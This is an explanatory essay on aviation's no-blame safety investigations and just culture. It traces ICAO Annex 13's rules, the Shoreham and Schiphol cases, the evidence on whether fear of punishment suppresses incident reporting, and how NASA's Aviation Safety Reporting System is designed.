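# Just culture and the separation of safety investigation from blame and prosecution

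## What a no-blame safety investigation is and why it exists

A safety investigation is an inquiry into an accident or a near miss whose only purpose is to prevent another one. It is called "no-blame" because the investigators do not decide who was at fault or who must pay. In civil aviation the rule comes from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, writes the Annex. States set up their own investigating bodies to apply it, such as the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States and the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) in Britain.

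Police, courts, regulators and employers still do their own work after the same accident. "Just culture" is a policy on how they should treat the people involved. They should not punish anyone for an honest error that fits that person's training and experience, but people remain answerable for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. The idea has spread from aviation to hospitals and other industries.

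### One crash and the inquiries after it

On 22 August 2015 a vintage Hawker Hunter jet failed to complete a looping manoeuvre at the Shoreham air show in southern England and hit the A27, a main road. The crash killed eleven men and injured thirteen other people, including the pilot, Andrew Hill. According to ITV News' *Timeline* (2019), the AAIB, Sussex Police and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which licenses British pilots, all opened investigations the next day. The coroner opened an inquest on 2 September and adjourned it.

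Nine years later the pilot's licences were still in dispute. *Your Regulation 6 Review* (2024), the CAA's decision letter to Hill, sets out the sequence. The AAIB published its main report in March 2017, and a jury acquitted Hill of gross negligence manslaughter in 2019. The AAIB then reviewed new material on whether a cognitive impairment had affected him in flight, and in December 2019 it reported no new and significant evidence of one. In December 2022 the coroner returned a conclusion of unlawful killing. CAA staff proposed revoking his licences in July 2023, and a CAA panel heard his challenge in October 2024. There were also civil claims. Mamul.am's *Shoreham airshow crash pilot cleared over deaths of 11 people* reports that a solicitor for some of the families said after the criminal verdict that compensation claims had settled.

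Lawyers use the term "parallel proceedings" for inquiries that run alongside a safety investigation. Each addresses a different question for a different audience. The table follows British practice and adds the public inquiry that governments sometimes call after a disaster.

| Inquiry | What it must establish | For whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety investigation | What caused the accident and what would prevent another | Regulators, operators, manufacturers and crews who can act on the findings |
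| Criminal case | Whether an accused person committed an offence, beyond reasonable doubt | The state, acting for the public |
| Civil suit | Whether someone breached a legal duty and owes compensation, on the balance of probabilities | The injured and the bereaved |
| Disciplinary or licensing action | Whether a person should keep a job or a licence | The employer or regulator, and the people it protects |
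| Inquest | Who died, and how, when and where | The bereaved and the public record |
| Public inquiry | Whatever its terms of reference require | The government that set it up, and the public |

A criminal trial and an inquest can reach conclusions that look contradictory because they answer different questions. The West Sussex Coroner's Court's *Ruling on Conclusions* (2022) explains why the coroner could find unlawful killing despite Hill's acquittal, which still stands. The jury had to be sure of guilt, but the coroner had only to find the elements of the offence more likely than not, because the UK Supreme Court had lowered the standard of proof for unlawful killing at inquests in 2020. A coroner's conclusion may attribute fault, but it may not appear to decide a named person's criminal liability or anyone's civil liability.

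### The two rules and their history

Two paragraphs of Annex 13, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), separate safety investigation from blame. Paragraph 3.1 makes the prevention of accidents and incidents the "sole objective" of an investigation and states: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Under paragraph 5.4.1, an investigation "shall be separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings to apportion blame or liability". A note to that paragraph suggests using one set of experts for the safety investigation and another for the legal proceedings, with some coordination at the accident site and in gathering facts.

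The Chicago Convention itself contains neither rule. Its Article 26 requires a state to hold an inquiry when certain accidents happen on its territory, to let the state where the aircraft is registered send observers, and to give that state the findings. The inquiry must follow ICAO's procedure only as far as the host state's laws permit. ICAO's governing Council adopted such a procedure on 11 April 1951. The second edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident Inquiry* (1966), kept the original title.

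The no-blame wording most likely dates from 1976, but sources differ. erebus.co.nz's *History of Accident Investigation*, a New Zealand account, credits the first Annex with the turn away from finding fault. In ICAO's table of amendments, the "objective of an investigation" first appears as a subject in the amendment that produced the fourth edition, which the Council adopted in December 1975 and which applied from August 1976. The same amendment gave certain investigation records privileged status, so the statement of purpose and the protection of records seem to have arrived together. The table lists subjects without their wording, so it cannot confirm that the no-blame sentence was added then. ICAO strengthened the provision in 1994. By the ninth edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2001), paragraph 3.1 had exactly the words it has today.

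ICAO added the separation rule later, in 1994, and only as a recommendation that legal proceedings "should" be separate from the investigation. ICAO's *Independence of the Investigation* (2008), a Secretariat paper for a meeting of member states, argued that after fourteen years as a recommendation, the rule should have the same force as paragraph 3.1. It warned that using safety investigations for other purposes could harm the progress of air safety. The tenth edition of ICAO's *Annex 13* (2010) uses "shall" instead of "should".

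That one word marks the difference between the two kinds of rule ICAO makes. ICAO regards a Standard as necessary for safety or regularity, and member states "will conform" to it. It regards a Recommended Practice as desirable, and they "will endeavour to conform". Under Article 38 of the Convention, a state that cannot comply with a Standard must notify ICAO how its own law or practice differs. ICAO invites such notices for Recommended Practices but does not require them. *Silence as Risk*, by the lawyers Stovold, Wilson and Bond (2026), describes Standards as binding, subject to notified differences, and Recommended Practices as advisory.

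The no-blame rule is binding only in a limited sense. When the Council adopted the first edition of Annex 13, it also resolved that states could deviate from any provision except the duties in Article 26. A state must therefore hold an inquiry, admit the observers and share the findings, but it may notify ICAO that it departs from the rule that the inquiry assigns no blame, or from the rule that keeps the inquiry separate from the courts. ICAO was publishing notified differences from Annex 13 by June 1952. An amendment of March 2026 reinforces the independence of safety investigations from criminal ones but adds no sanctions. The no-blame rule gets most of its practical force from national or regional law, which in Britain consists of domestic regulations and a 2010 EU regulation kept after Brexit.

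### The argument for separation

The usual case for keeping a safety investigation away from blame rests on four premises:

1. Preventing accidents requires information about how earlier accidents and near misses happened.
2. Only people who risk punishment hold some of that information.
3. They will withhold it if others can use it against them.
4. The prevention lost through their silence is worth more than the punishment lost by protecting what they say.

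If all four hold, a state should have at least one inquiry to which people can speak without supplying evidence against themselves.

Everything on the list except the last item is a claim of fact. Few would dispute that prevention needs information, but how much of that information is known only to the people at risk varies a good deal from case to case. At Shoreham, investigators established without the pilot's help that the aircraft entered its manoeuvre at about 310 knots and reached only about 2,700 feet at the top. But Hill, the pilot, told them that he normally aimed to enter at 350 knots or more, use full thrust on the way up, and reach at least 3,500 feet at the top, and that he would abandon the manoeuvre if he was lower than that. The AAIB could then compare the flight with the pilot's own plan as well as with the ground. In a near miss that left no wreckage and set off no alarm,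 the person who made the mistake may be the only one who knows that anything happened.

The case for no-blame investigation rests mainly on the claim that people withhold information when they fear how it will be used, and aviation bodies tend to assert this claim. In the 2001 edition, ICAO warned that if statements given voluntarily were used in disciplinary, civil or criminal proceedings, people might "no longer" disclose such information openly to investigators. According to MLAANZ's *No-Blame Focus Works Well for Accident Investigations* (2022), Martin Sawyers, then chief executive of New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission, told a conference of maritime lawyers that people can open up because they do not fear prosecution. Both statements come from organizations that depend on the claim being true. They are good evidence of what investigators believe, but showing how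 people at risk behave would require something more like a survey or a reporting rate.

How much punishment to give up in order to prevent accidents is a value judgement. Future passengers, whom nobody can name, benefit, but those who lose out include identifiable bereaved families, who may think a wrongdoer should answer for a death even if this makes no one safer. The judgement also depends on facts, because if the threat of punishment makes pilots more careful, reducing that threat will lead to some deaths too. ICAO does not fix the answer for every case. It lets a designated authority release protected records when the need for them outweighs the likely harm to present and future investigations.

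The argument is also narrower than people sometimes assume. It supports only restricting the use of what people tell safety investigators. A prosecutor who builds a case from radar data, wreckage and separate police interviews uses none of those statements, so the four premises give no reason to forbid the prosecution. To justify ending prosecutions for honest error, one needs an additional premise, for example that the mere prospect of a trial silences people even when their statements are protected.

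Another reason for separation, unrelated to candour, is that an inquiry into guilt need not examine much of what matters for prevention. A solicitor for people affected by the crash observed in Irwin Mitchell's *Attention Turns To Full Inquest As Pilot Cleared Of 11 Counts* that the Shoreham trial had looked purely at the pilot's actions. The AAIB listed six contributory factors. Several concerned the pilot, including his lack of formal training in how to escape from the manoeuvre he was flying in a Hunter. Others were that the display took place above members of the public in an area the organisers did not control, and that no provisions existed to limit the harm if an aircraft came down there. These matter a great deal to the safety of future air shows, whether or not the pilot is convicted. The AAIB's recommendations led the CAA to change how it regulated air shows, and by the end of the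 inquest the coroner saw no need to add to them, according to 1 Crown Office Row's *Shoreham air crash inquests conclude with finding of unlawful killing* (2022).

### No-blame, just culture and impunity

The people running a "no-blame" inquiry or reporting scheme will not assign fault, but the label does not restrict what anyone else may do. "Just culture" describes a policy towards people. The psychologist James Reason gave it its first full theory in 1997, as the part of an organization's safety culture that builds enough trust for staff to report their mistakes. Such a policy does assign fault, because it must separate honest errors from gross or wilful ones. Neither idea implies impunity, which would mean that nobody may punish the person at all.

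A hypothetical case from the Shoreham coroner's ruling helps distinguish no-blame investigation, just culture and prosecution. She imagined a pilot who crashes and kills a passenger while drunk, under the influence of cocaine and without a licence to carry passengers. A no-blame investigation would record the alcohol and the missing licence as facts, without assigning fault, and recommend measures that might prevent a repeat. If the pilot survived, a just culture policy would offer no protection, and a prosecutor could bring charges. If a pilot instead misread an altimeter in a way that any pilot with the same training might, the safety report would take the same form, but under a just culture policy the employer and the regulator should refrain from punishment.

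A country can have no-blame safety investigations without a just culture, or the reverse. Its investigators may avoid blame while its prosecutors charge every pilot who survives a fatal crash. An airline may also treat its staff fairly in a country with no independent investigators.

### Why a finding of cause can read as blame

ICAO has tried to separate cause from fault through its definition of "causes". The current Annex defines them as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and adds that identifying them "does not imply the assignment of fault". The 2001 definition did not include that statement.

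But a good safety report has to contain most of the facts that make up negligence. To find someone negligent, a court asks what they did, what a competent person would have done, and whether the difference caused the harm. An investigator explaining a crash must usually describe what the pilot did and how it led to the impact, and can seldom call something a deviation without stating the normal practice. The reader then only has to judge how bad the deviation was. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau acknowledges this problem in *Purpose of safety investigations*, which describes a balance between using material that could imply adverse comment and properly explaining what happened and why.

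At the Shoreham inquest, the West Sussex coroner judged for herself how badly the aircraft was flown. The High Court had limited her evidence of how the crash happened to the AAIB's findings, and she noted that the AAIB had not commented on the standard of flying. AAIB reports open with a caveat that it is "inappropriate" to use them to assign fault or blame. The coroner held that the caveat's statement of purpose reflected the law, but that the warning against using the report was the AAIB's own addition and did not bind a coroner. The AAIB's counsel accepted that she could base a finding of unlawful killing on the facts in the report, provided she added no facts or inferences of her own.

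She then counted the errors the AAIB had recorded, noted two points at which the pilot might have recovered, and concluded that on the balance of probabilities the flying was bad enough to meet the test for gross negligence manslaughter. Hill objected that this was unfair because he could not use the material he had put before the criminal court and no pilot had given evidence about professional standards. She decided that she did not need expert evidence on those standards. The High Court refused him judicial review and he later withdrew his challenge, according to *High Court refuses judicial review of senior coroner's conclusion*, published by Stewarts, solicitors for some of the families. The CAA's staff also relied mainly on the AAIB's findings when they proposed to take away his licences.

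One fact that counted against Hill was that he had flown about 800 feet below his "own stated minimum" at the top of the loop. Hill had given the AAIB that minimum himself. British law restricts the use of statements and recordings in the AAIB's files, but the CAA notes that the restriction does not cover information in a published final report. Under Annex 13, investigators may include protected material in that report only when it is pertinent to the analysis of the accident. An admission is therefore more likely to be published, and so become available for others to use, if it helps explain the crash.

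## Does fear of punishment suppress reporting?

Supporters of just culture often rely on a single case. In 1998 two airliners nearly collided at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, and a prosecutor took three air traffic controllers to court over it. Supporters say that controllers then filed only half as many incident reports. If the prosecution caused that drop, it is direct evidence that people report less when others may use their reports against them.

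The controllers' employer did record a somewhat smaller fall, but its count was back at the old level by 2004. Fear is a plausible cause, but the numbers are small and other things changed in the same years. Evidence from Denmark and from hospitals suggests that people often fear their employers, their colleagues or the press at least as much as the courts.

### The near-collision and the trial

At 10.32 on 10 December 1998 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 with 138 people on board began its take-off run at Schiphol. The crew saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway ahead and stopped before reaching it. No one was injured.

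Low cloud hid the runways from the control tower, so the controllers were relying on radar and radio. Flight Safety Foundation's *Rejected Takeoff Prevents Runway Collision After System of ATC Defenses Fails* (2001), which is based on the Dutch accident board's report, explains how they came to clear the 767 for takeoff. An airport van was escorting the tow, and its driver asked an assistant controller for permission to cross without giving his route. She told the trainee controller handling the runway that the tow was heading for a parking area called the S apron, when it was coming from there. The trainee later looked at the ground radar, saw a target beside the runway on the apron side, and concluded that the tow had finished crossing, though it had not yet started. When the driver then radioed that he was beginning to cross, the trainee assumed he was reporting the runway clear.

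LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control provider, completed its own safety investigation in March 1999. It found that the buttons for the lights guarding the runway had ambiguous labels, that the assistant had no ground-radar screen at her position, and that the trainee's coach was also supervising the tower. All 23 of its recommendations concerned issues such as design, staffing and coaching, according to *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022), an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary. The tower did not record its ground radar. Investigators could reconstruct roughly what the trainee had seen by placing aircraft and vehicles on the airfield, but only he could tell them how he had interpreted it.

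Brüggen and Smeitink (2014), who were LVNL's safety manager and an airport manager at Schiphol, write that the captain of the 767 had reported the incident to the aviation police. A prosecutor charged the trainee, the coach and the assistant with providing air traffic control in a way that was, or could be, dangerous. The first court acquitted the assistant and fined the other two about 450 US dollars. Both sides appealed, and in late 2002 a higher court found all three guilty but imposed no penalty. It accepted that the tower's facilities had been "less than optimal" and that the prosecution had deeply affected the controllers' lives. It also considered the prosecutor's indication that this was something of a test case.

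The date of the first trial is uncertain. Brüggen and Smeitink date it to 2000. SKYbrary gives August 2001 but also places it a year and a half after the incident, which would be mid-2000.

### Where the 50% figure comes from

Moxon, a journalist writing in Flight International, cites Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organization, for the claim that the prosecution cut the number of reports from Dutch controllers by 50%. An editorial in Flight International credits the figure to LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control agency, and dates the fall from the prosecution in 2000. SKYbrary says the fall happened over the years of legal proceedings, while LVNL (2024), a note on the agency's own safety practices, puts it after the convictions of 2002. Houtman (2009), *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, a master's thesis at Lund University, cites a 2003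 work by Brüggen. The claim therefore appears to originate with LVNL, and probably with Brüggen, its safety manager.

CANSO's *Safety Evolution Guide*, which the trade body for air traffic control providers published to describe LVNL's methods, prints the yearly counts.

| Year | Reported occurrences caused by air traffic control | What else was happening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 45 | First trial (probable date) |
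| 2001 | 36 | Case continues |
| 2002 | 26 | Appeal court convicts all three controllers |
| 2003 | 27 | LVNL is tracking runway incursions and asking for reports of them |
| 2004 | 45 | Legal protection for reporters is still two years away |

From 2000 to 2002 the count fell by 42%. "Halved" either rounds that up generously or comes from another count. The count covers only occurrences that air traffic control itself caused, a small category compared with the roughly 2,000 reports of all kinds that LVNL now analyses each year. CANSO does not specify whether controllers or pilots reported them. The series begins in 2000, when the case was already under way, so it contains no ordinary year from before the incident. If controllers had already become wary of reporting by then, the true fall was larger than 42%.

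LVNL's later dating does not fit these counts. Houtman dates the appeal verdict to 8 November 2002, when most of that year's reports must already have been filed. In 2003, the first full year after the verdict, the count rose by one. If the case did deter controllers from reporting, it did so while it was still in the courts.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the dip. If such reports arrived at random around a steady average of 36 a year, five yearly totals would vary this much about one time in twenty. However, people noticed this run of years because it contained a dip, which weakens the test.

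Mistakes may also have become less common. LVNL had 23 recommendations to act on, and the appeal court mentioned improvements made after the incident. Controllers may also have become more careful once they knew that an error could put them on trial, though Hudson, in *Drawing the Line*, a paper annexed to a Dutch parliamentary document, denied that there was any evidence of such an effect on aviation professionals. The return to 45 in 2004 also counts against a lasting improvement. However, Brüggen and Smeitink recall that when LVNL started to track runway incursions (the unauthorized presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway), it had to tell people that it wanted them reported, and the number reported then went up. Their chart of incursions begins in 2003, so some of the 2004 rise may have happened because LVNL asked for reports. The legal protection that Dutch reporters now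 have cannot explain the rise, because it dates from 2006.

Two details support fear as the explanation. According to CANSO, LVNL's staff went on reporting only "comfortable" incidents and cooperated less with investigations, as people protecting themselves would, though controllers who were simply angry about the case might have done the same. Erik Merckx, a safety official at Eurocontrol, told Flight International that no similar fall had appeared across Europe, so the cause was probably local, although Eurocontrol's central reporting system was then too new for a reliable comparison.

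### Houtman's interviews

Houtman examined whether a judicial investigation leads to fewer reports, even when no prosecution follows. The thesis draws on 57 interviews, 35 questionnaires from student pilots and 165 accident reports published since 1958. Some of the pilots and controllers had been through a police or prosecutor's investigation, and the others served as a rough comparison group. Houtman also interviewed police, lawyers, judges, journalists and insurers.

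Many of the answers support the theory that fear of punishment suppresses reporting. Pilots and controllers said they reported what the recorders would reveal anyway and kept quiet about other things. After police demanded maritime pilots' incident report forms, the pilots filed fewer of them and held closed meetings to learn from one another. Reports also fell after prosecutors pursued a train driver over an accident.

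Other findings in the thesis suggest that fear of punishment does not always suppress reporting. Two Dutch airlines had each had an accident that led to a judicial investigation, and in one case to a prosecution. Houtman asked both whether reporting had dropped, and neither had seen any effect after the accident, the start of the prosecution or the sentencing. One supplied a graph with a dip in 2003 that it could not connect to the investigation, and it attributed a later rise to a reporting campaign. Houtman suggests that controllers may react more strongly because they talk to many colleagues during a shift while a pilot works with one, but did not investigate this in depth. Interviewees also seldom gave fear of judicial investigation as their first reason for not reporting. Their other reasons included shame and the inconvenience of making a report.

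Houtman nevertheless considered the hypothesis proven, because interviewees saw the judicial system as a threat after they had reported something. But people can feel threatened and still report, as staff at the two airlines may have done.

Most interviewees who had faced a judicial investigation had talked freely to the police, with little idea of their legal position. When Houtman took one young pilot through an imaginary collision, she said she would tell the police honestly that she had not seen the other aircraft, and she was appalled to learn that they might arrest her for it. This complicates the usual account of fear, because people cannot be deterred by a danger they do not know about. If prosecution silences anyone, it probably does so through news of a case, which would explain why a well-publicized trial had more effect in a close-knit control tower than the law already in force.

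Houtman had spent some 20 years in the Dutch aviation police and had come to doubt the value of punishing front-line staff before going to work for LVNL. Sidney Dekker, a prominent critic of prosecuting professionals for error, supervised the study. Houtman chose most interviewees through personal contacts, and several people with experience of prosecution declined to take part. All of this would tend to favour the hypothesis, so the results that go against it deserve more weight than they would in a neutral study.

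### What happened when Denmark removed the threat

Denmark tried the reverse of the Dutch prosecution, on a larger scale, after its own reporting fell. In 1997 the Danish aviation authority had to release the contents of occurrence reports under the freedom of information law. Operators protested, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the authority supplementary information. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors. This fall is less well known than the Dutch one, and it was not triggered by a trial.

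A Danish law that took effect in August 2001 made flight safety reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), people who report an incident within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, with exceptions such as accidents, gross negligence and substance abuse. Those who fail to report can be fined.

At Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider, reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, roughly tripled in the first year under the new rules. Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the work of a joint industry and government group, gives a rise from 15 to between 40 and 50. Total reports rose from 15 to 980, but the second total covers more types of event, because controllers now also had to report departures from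 clearances, procedural lapses and equipment failures. The same 15 appears in both comparisons, which suggests that the old system had collected almost nothing except losses of separation.

Pilots' reports rose by more than 75% under the new system, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a government paper for an ICAO conference. The increase lasted beyond any initial enthusiasm. The authority received 3,617 reports from all groups in 2002, and in March 2007 Christensen gave an average of about 3,700 a year.

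Immunity was only part of the change. Naviair's management wrote to every controller, its investigators held briefings, and it set up a new department to investigate reports and tell the people who filed them what had come of them. Reporting also became a legal duty. Such a duty is hard to enforce when nobody else noticed the mistake, but a loss of separation usually has other witnesses. If a Danish pilot reports a situation that a controller created, the controller is protected from punishment only if he or she reports it too. This makes staying silent riskier than reporting, so some of the new reports may have come from people who still feared punishment and reported to avoid it.

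The Danish figures are therefore good evidence that the whole package increased reporting, but they cannot isolate the effect of the promise of immunity.

### What hospitals add

Research on health care repeatedly finds that staff fear reporting. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a scoping review, found that nurses feared discipline, demotion, financial penalties, losing their jobs and legal action. In one study it covers, 53% said that co-workers blamed them when an error occurred. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of the English National Health Service, found the same fear of consequences in several kinds of service. In one of its studies, many participants in focus groups on mental health care thought that incident reports were mainly for working out whom to blame. Ambulance staff in another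 study also described a history of fear, but said that things had improved.

These studies show what staff say they fear. Research that measures whether this fear reduces reporting is much harder to find. *Just culture and its influence on nurse interns' willingness to report*, for instance, surveyed 163 interns at five Egyptian university hospitals at a single point in time. Such a survey can show whether opinions about fairness are associated with a stated willingness to report near misses, but not which came first or whether anyone later filed a report.

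The evidence on whether fear of punishment suppresses reporting is thin. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a systematic review, covered 44 studies of what organizations and their leaders do after an incident. None of them followed staff afterward to see whether the response affected how often they reported incidents.

A few studies have changed working conditions and then looked at reporting. In *From blame to learning*, researchers gave head nurses a just culture programme. Silence among the staff nurses fell and error reporting rose. The programme was aimed at managers, so if it worked by reducing fear, it reduced fear of people inside the hospital.

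*A Safety Evaluation of the Impact of Maternity-Orientated Human Factors Training* found that staff in one maternity unit did not report more events after training, although they felt that reporting an incident brought less individual blame and were readier to question people in authority. Less blame may not be enough to increase reporting if staff are short of time or expect nothing to come of a report. Staff may also have started to settle problems by speaking up on the spot, which would be good for patients but would not show up in the number of reports.

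*Effectiveness of an educational intervention to improve the safety culture* describes a randomized trial in primary care, the best design of the group. Staff attended a two-hour workshop, recorded and analysed incidents for 15 days, and received feedback. Afterwards, their odds of having reported three or more events were almost 14 times those of the control group, but this estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 2.4 to 354. For reporting one or two events, the odds ratio was 1.14, with an interval that easily includes no effect. Recording incidents was also part of the intervention, so the design itself would tend to raise the count. The intervention did not change the penalties for error, so the result is stronger evidence about the effects of practice and feedback than about fear.

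### Employers as well as prosecutors

The hospital studies mostly concern managers and colleagues, but the same issue arose in aviation after a recent American accident. On 29 January 2025, a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that her investigators had found "numerous people who were afraid to talk to us". She was describing the difficulty of getting information from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. She said that she had made everyone at the NTSB's own hearing on the accident promise not to retaliate, and that retaliation happened anyway. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year's DCA* (2026) reports her testimony.

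Employers and superiors carry out this kind of retaliation, so a law that barred prosecutors from using witness statements would not have stopped it. The NTSB's own approach to blame did not stop it either. *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision over the Potomac* (Homendy, 2026), given at the January public meeting on the draft report, describes human error in complex systems as a consequence of deeper failures and lists accidents in which the NTSB had declined to blame individuals. Witnesses had good reason to expect fair treatment from the investigators, but the NTSB does not decide who gets promoted at the FAA.

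Homendy gave no figures or details of the retaliation, and the NTSB was in open dispute with the FAA over neglected safety recommendations. In 2007, an official of the controllers' union also complained that the FAA's air traffic arm practised "a blame and punishment culture", while the FAA's deputy administrator insisted that the agency's safety culture was very strong (Paylor 2007). A union has its own reasons to criticize an employer, but the two complaints came almost two decades apart and from organizations with different interests.

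The Washington witnesses could also hide less by staying silent than the Schiphol controllers could. A near miss can go unknown if nobody reports it, but everyone knows about a fatal crash, so fear can only affect how much investigators learn about its causes. EATM's *Just Culture Guidance Material for Interfacing with the Judicial* (2022), a Eurocontrol document, warns that court proceedings after an accident can make people less willing to cooperate, particularly if they begin at the same time as the safety investigation. Report counts cannot detect this loss of information, which would require comparing what witnesses said with what they knew.

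### What a change in the count can mean

A count of reports depends on how many things go wrong and on how many of those people report. Christensen lists 23 runway incursions in Danish private flying in 2002, then 52, 31, 18 and 9. The authority had run a safety campaign in the autumn of 2002 and interpreted the numbers as gradual improvement. This is reasonable, since the campaign may first have encouraged reports and then reduced incursions. But the fall from 52 to 9 is much steeper than the one at LVNL, which almost everyone interprets as evidence that people stopped reporting. The counts alone fit either explanation, so both interpretations depend on what people knew about the circumstances.

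Reports can also give a distorted picture when nobody fears punishment. Hudson describes a study at a petrochemical company in which the near misses that staff reported had different underlying causes from the actual accidents. The reports focused more on hardware and design than on organization and conflicting goals. Hudson attributes this to people reporting what they thought someone could fix. Reducing the threat of punishment would not change that tendency.

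LVNL's figures and the Danish ones also come from organizations with a stake in the results. LVNL wanted the law changed, took its case to the press and parliament, and by its own account used the fall in reports to persuade the Dutch government and European bodies. The Danish figures come from the authority and the provider that were running the new system. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it does affect which figures the public sees. LVNL calls its experience one of the only reported cases among air traffic control providers. A provider whose reports held steady after a prosecution would have had little reason to announce it, and the two Dutch airlines answered only because Houtman asked.

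A better test would compare reports with a record that does not depend on anyone's honesty, such as losses of separation detected automatically by radar. If reports of these events fell after a prosecution while the number detected stayed level, fear or resentment would be by far the most likely cause. Neither the Dutch nor the Danish figures include such a comparison.

Fear of punishment very likely stops some people from reporting some events. Pilots, controllers and nurses in several countries say it does, and they describe leaving out the kinds of things that someone afraid of punishment would. It is also more likely than not that the Schiphol prosecution reduced reporting at LVNL for about three years. But the 50% figure should not be used to predict the effect of prosecutions elsewhere, because it rests on a difference of 19 reports at one organization, and two airlines in the same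 country saw no effect on reporting from the judicial investigations of their own accidents. It is unknown whether the unfiled reports would have prevented any accidents.

Houtman's interviewees seldom gave prosecution as their main reason for not reporting, which may be the most useful finding for anyone designing protection for people who report. A government that stops prosecutors from using reports but lets employers punish the people who file them may be addressing the smaller of the two fears.

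## Designing a reporting scheme that people will use

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is an American scheme that lets anyone involved in flying report a hazard or a mistake, including their own. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, and the space agency NASA runs it. It has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976, and NASA now runs a similar scheme for railways.

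ASRS grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

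### Mandatory or voluntary

Reporting to ASRS is voluntary, but reports that other rules require remain compulsory. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the terms, invites reports from pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and "any other person".

European Union law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires captains, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers, ground handlers and several other groups to report listed kinds of occurrence, such as near collisions and system malfunctions, within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. They normally report to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency. Employers and governments must also run voluntary systems for hazards that are not on the list and for people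 who have no duty to report.

A duty to report, like Denmark's, is hard to enforce when only one person knows of the mistake. If a pilot misreads a chart and nobody notices, it will be reported only if the pilot is willing to do so.

### Anonymous or confidential

An anonymous scheme never learns who filed a report, while a confidential one learns the name and keeps it secret. ASRS starts out confidential and ends up anonymous. Each form has an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA stamps and sends back. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the steps:

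1. Staff record the date and time at which each report arrives.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days and decide how to handle it. If it describes a hazard that needs attention, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever has the power to fix it.
3. Analysts group reports of the same event and choose which ones to study in detail. They may telephone a reporter to clear up something in the account.
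4. They remove everything that could identify people, return the strip and delete the data on it.
5. After checking the coding of the reports they have studied, they add them to a public database.
6. NASA destroys the originals.

The strip lets analysts ask the reporter questions, which they could not do in a fully anonymous scheme. It also gives the reporter proof of filing, which the FAA requires before it will waive a penalty.

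If NASA kept names for longer, analysts could contact a reporter again when a similar event occurred a year later, but a court or a journalist could also try to obtain the names. Once NASA has returned the strip, it has no name to disclose. The FAA said in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

To protect names, the European regulation requires employers to appoint people to handle reports independently, and lets other staff see personal details only when an investigation makes this absolutely necessary. National databases may never contain names. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) acknowledges that these protections work less well in small organisations, where colleagues can often guess from the circumstances who was involved.

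### Who receives the reports

The FAA set up its reporting programme in the spring of 1975 and within months agreed that NASA should handle the reports. The FAA had recognized that its role as regulator and enforcer would discourage people from trusting and using the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, the main American association of private pilots. NASA had researchers who studied human performance in the cockpit, and it had no power to fine pilots or suspend their licences.

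In its first days ASRS received about 400 reports a month. The monthly average was 11,000 in 2025, according to the trade publication AIN (2025), and NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) records 11,992 reports for June 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots filed almost half of the June reports, and controllers filed 432.

Most of these reports now reach NASA through the reporter's airline. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to renew permission to collect the reports, estimates that ASRS may receive 126,000 in a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100 from their own reporting systems. Forwarding spares staff from writing the same report twice, but in about 85% of cases the employer has the report before NASA does. NASA's independence from the regulator does little to help a mechanic who mainly fears a manager. A high number of reports also doesn't necessarily show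 that people trust NASA, since many of them were reporting to their airline.

### Which sanctions the FAA waives

The FAA promises limited immunity, which means that people who report will escape some sanctions under stated conditions. It will not seek a report from NASA, and it will not use one, or information derived from one, in an enforcement action unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. A federal regulation contains the same ban on use.

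The other part deals with violations that the FAA discovers in some other way, for example from radar data. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of the following are true:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of aviation law in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
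- The person can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have.

The FAA's stated reason is that filing a report indicates "a constructive attitude", which tends to prevent further violations.

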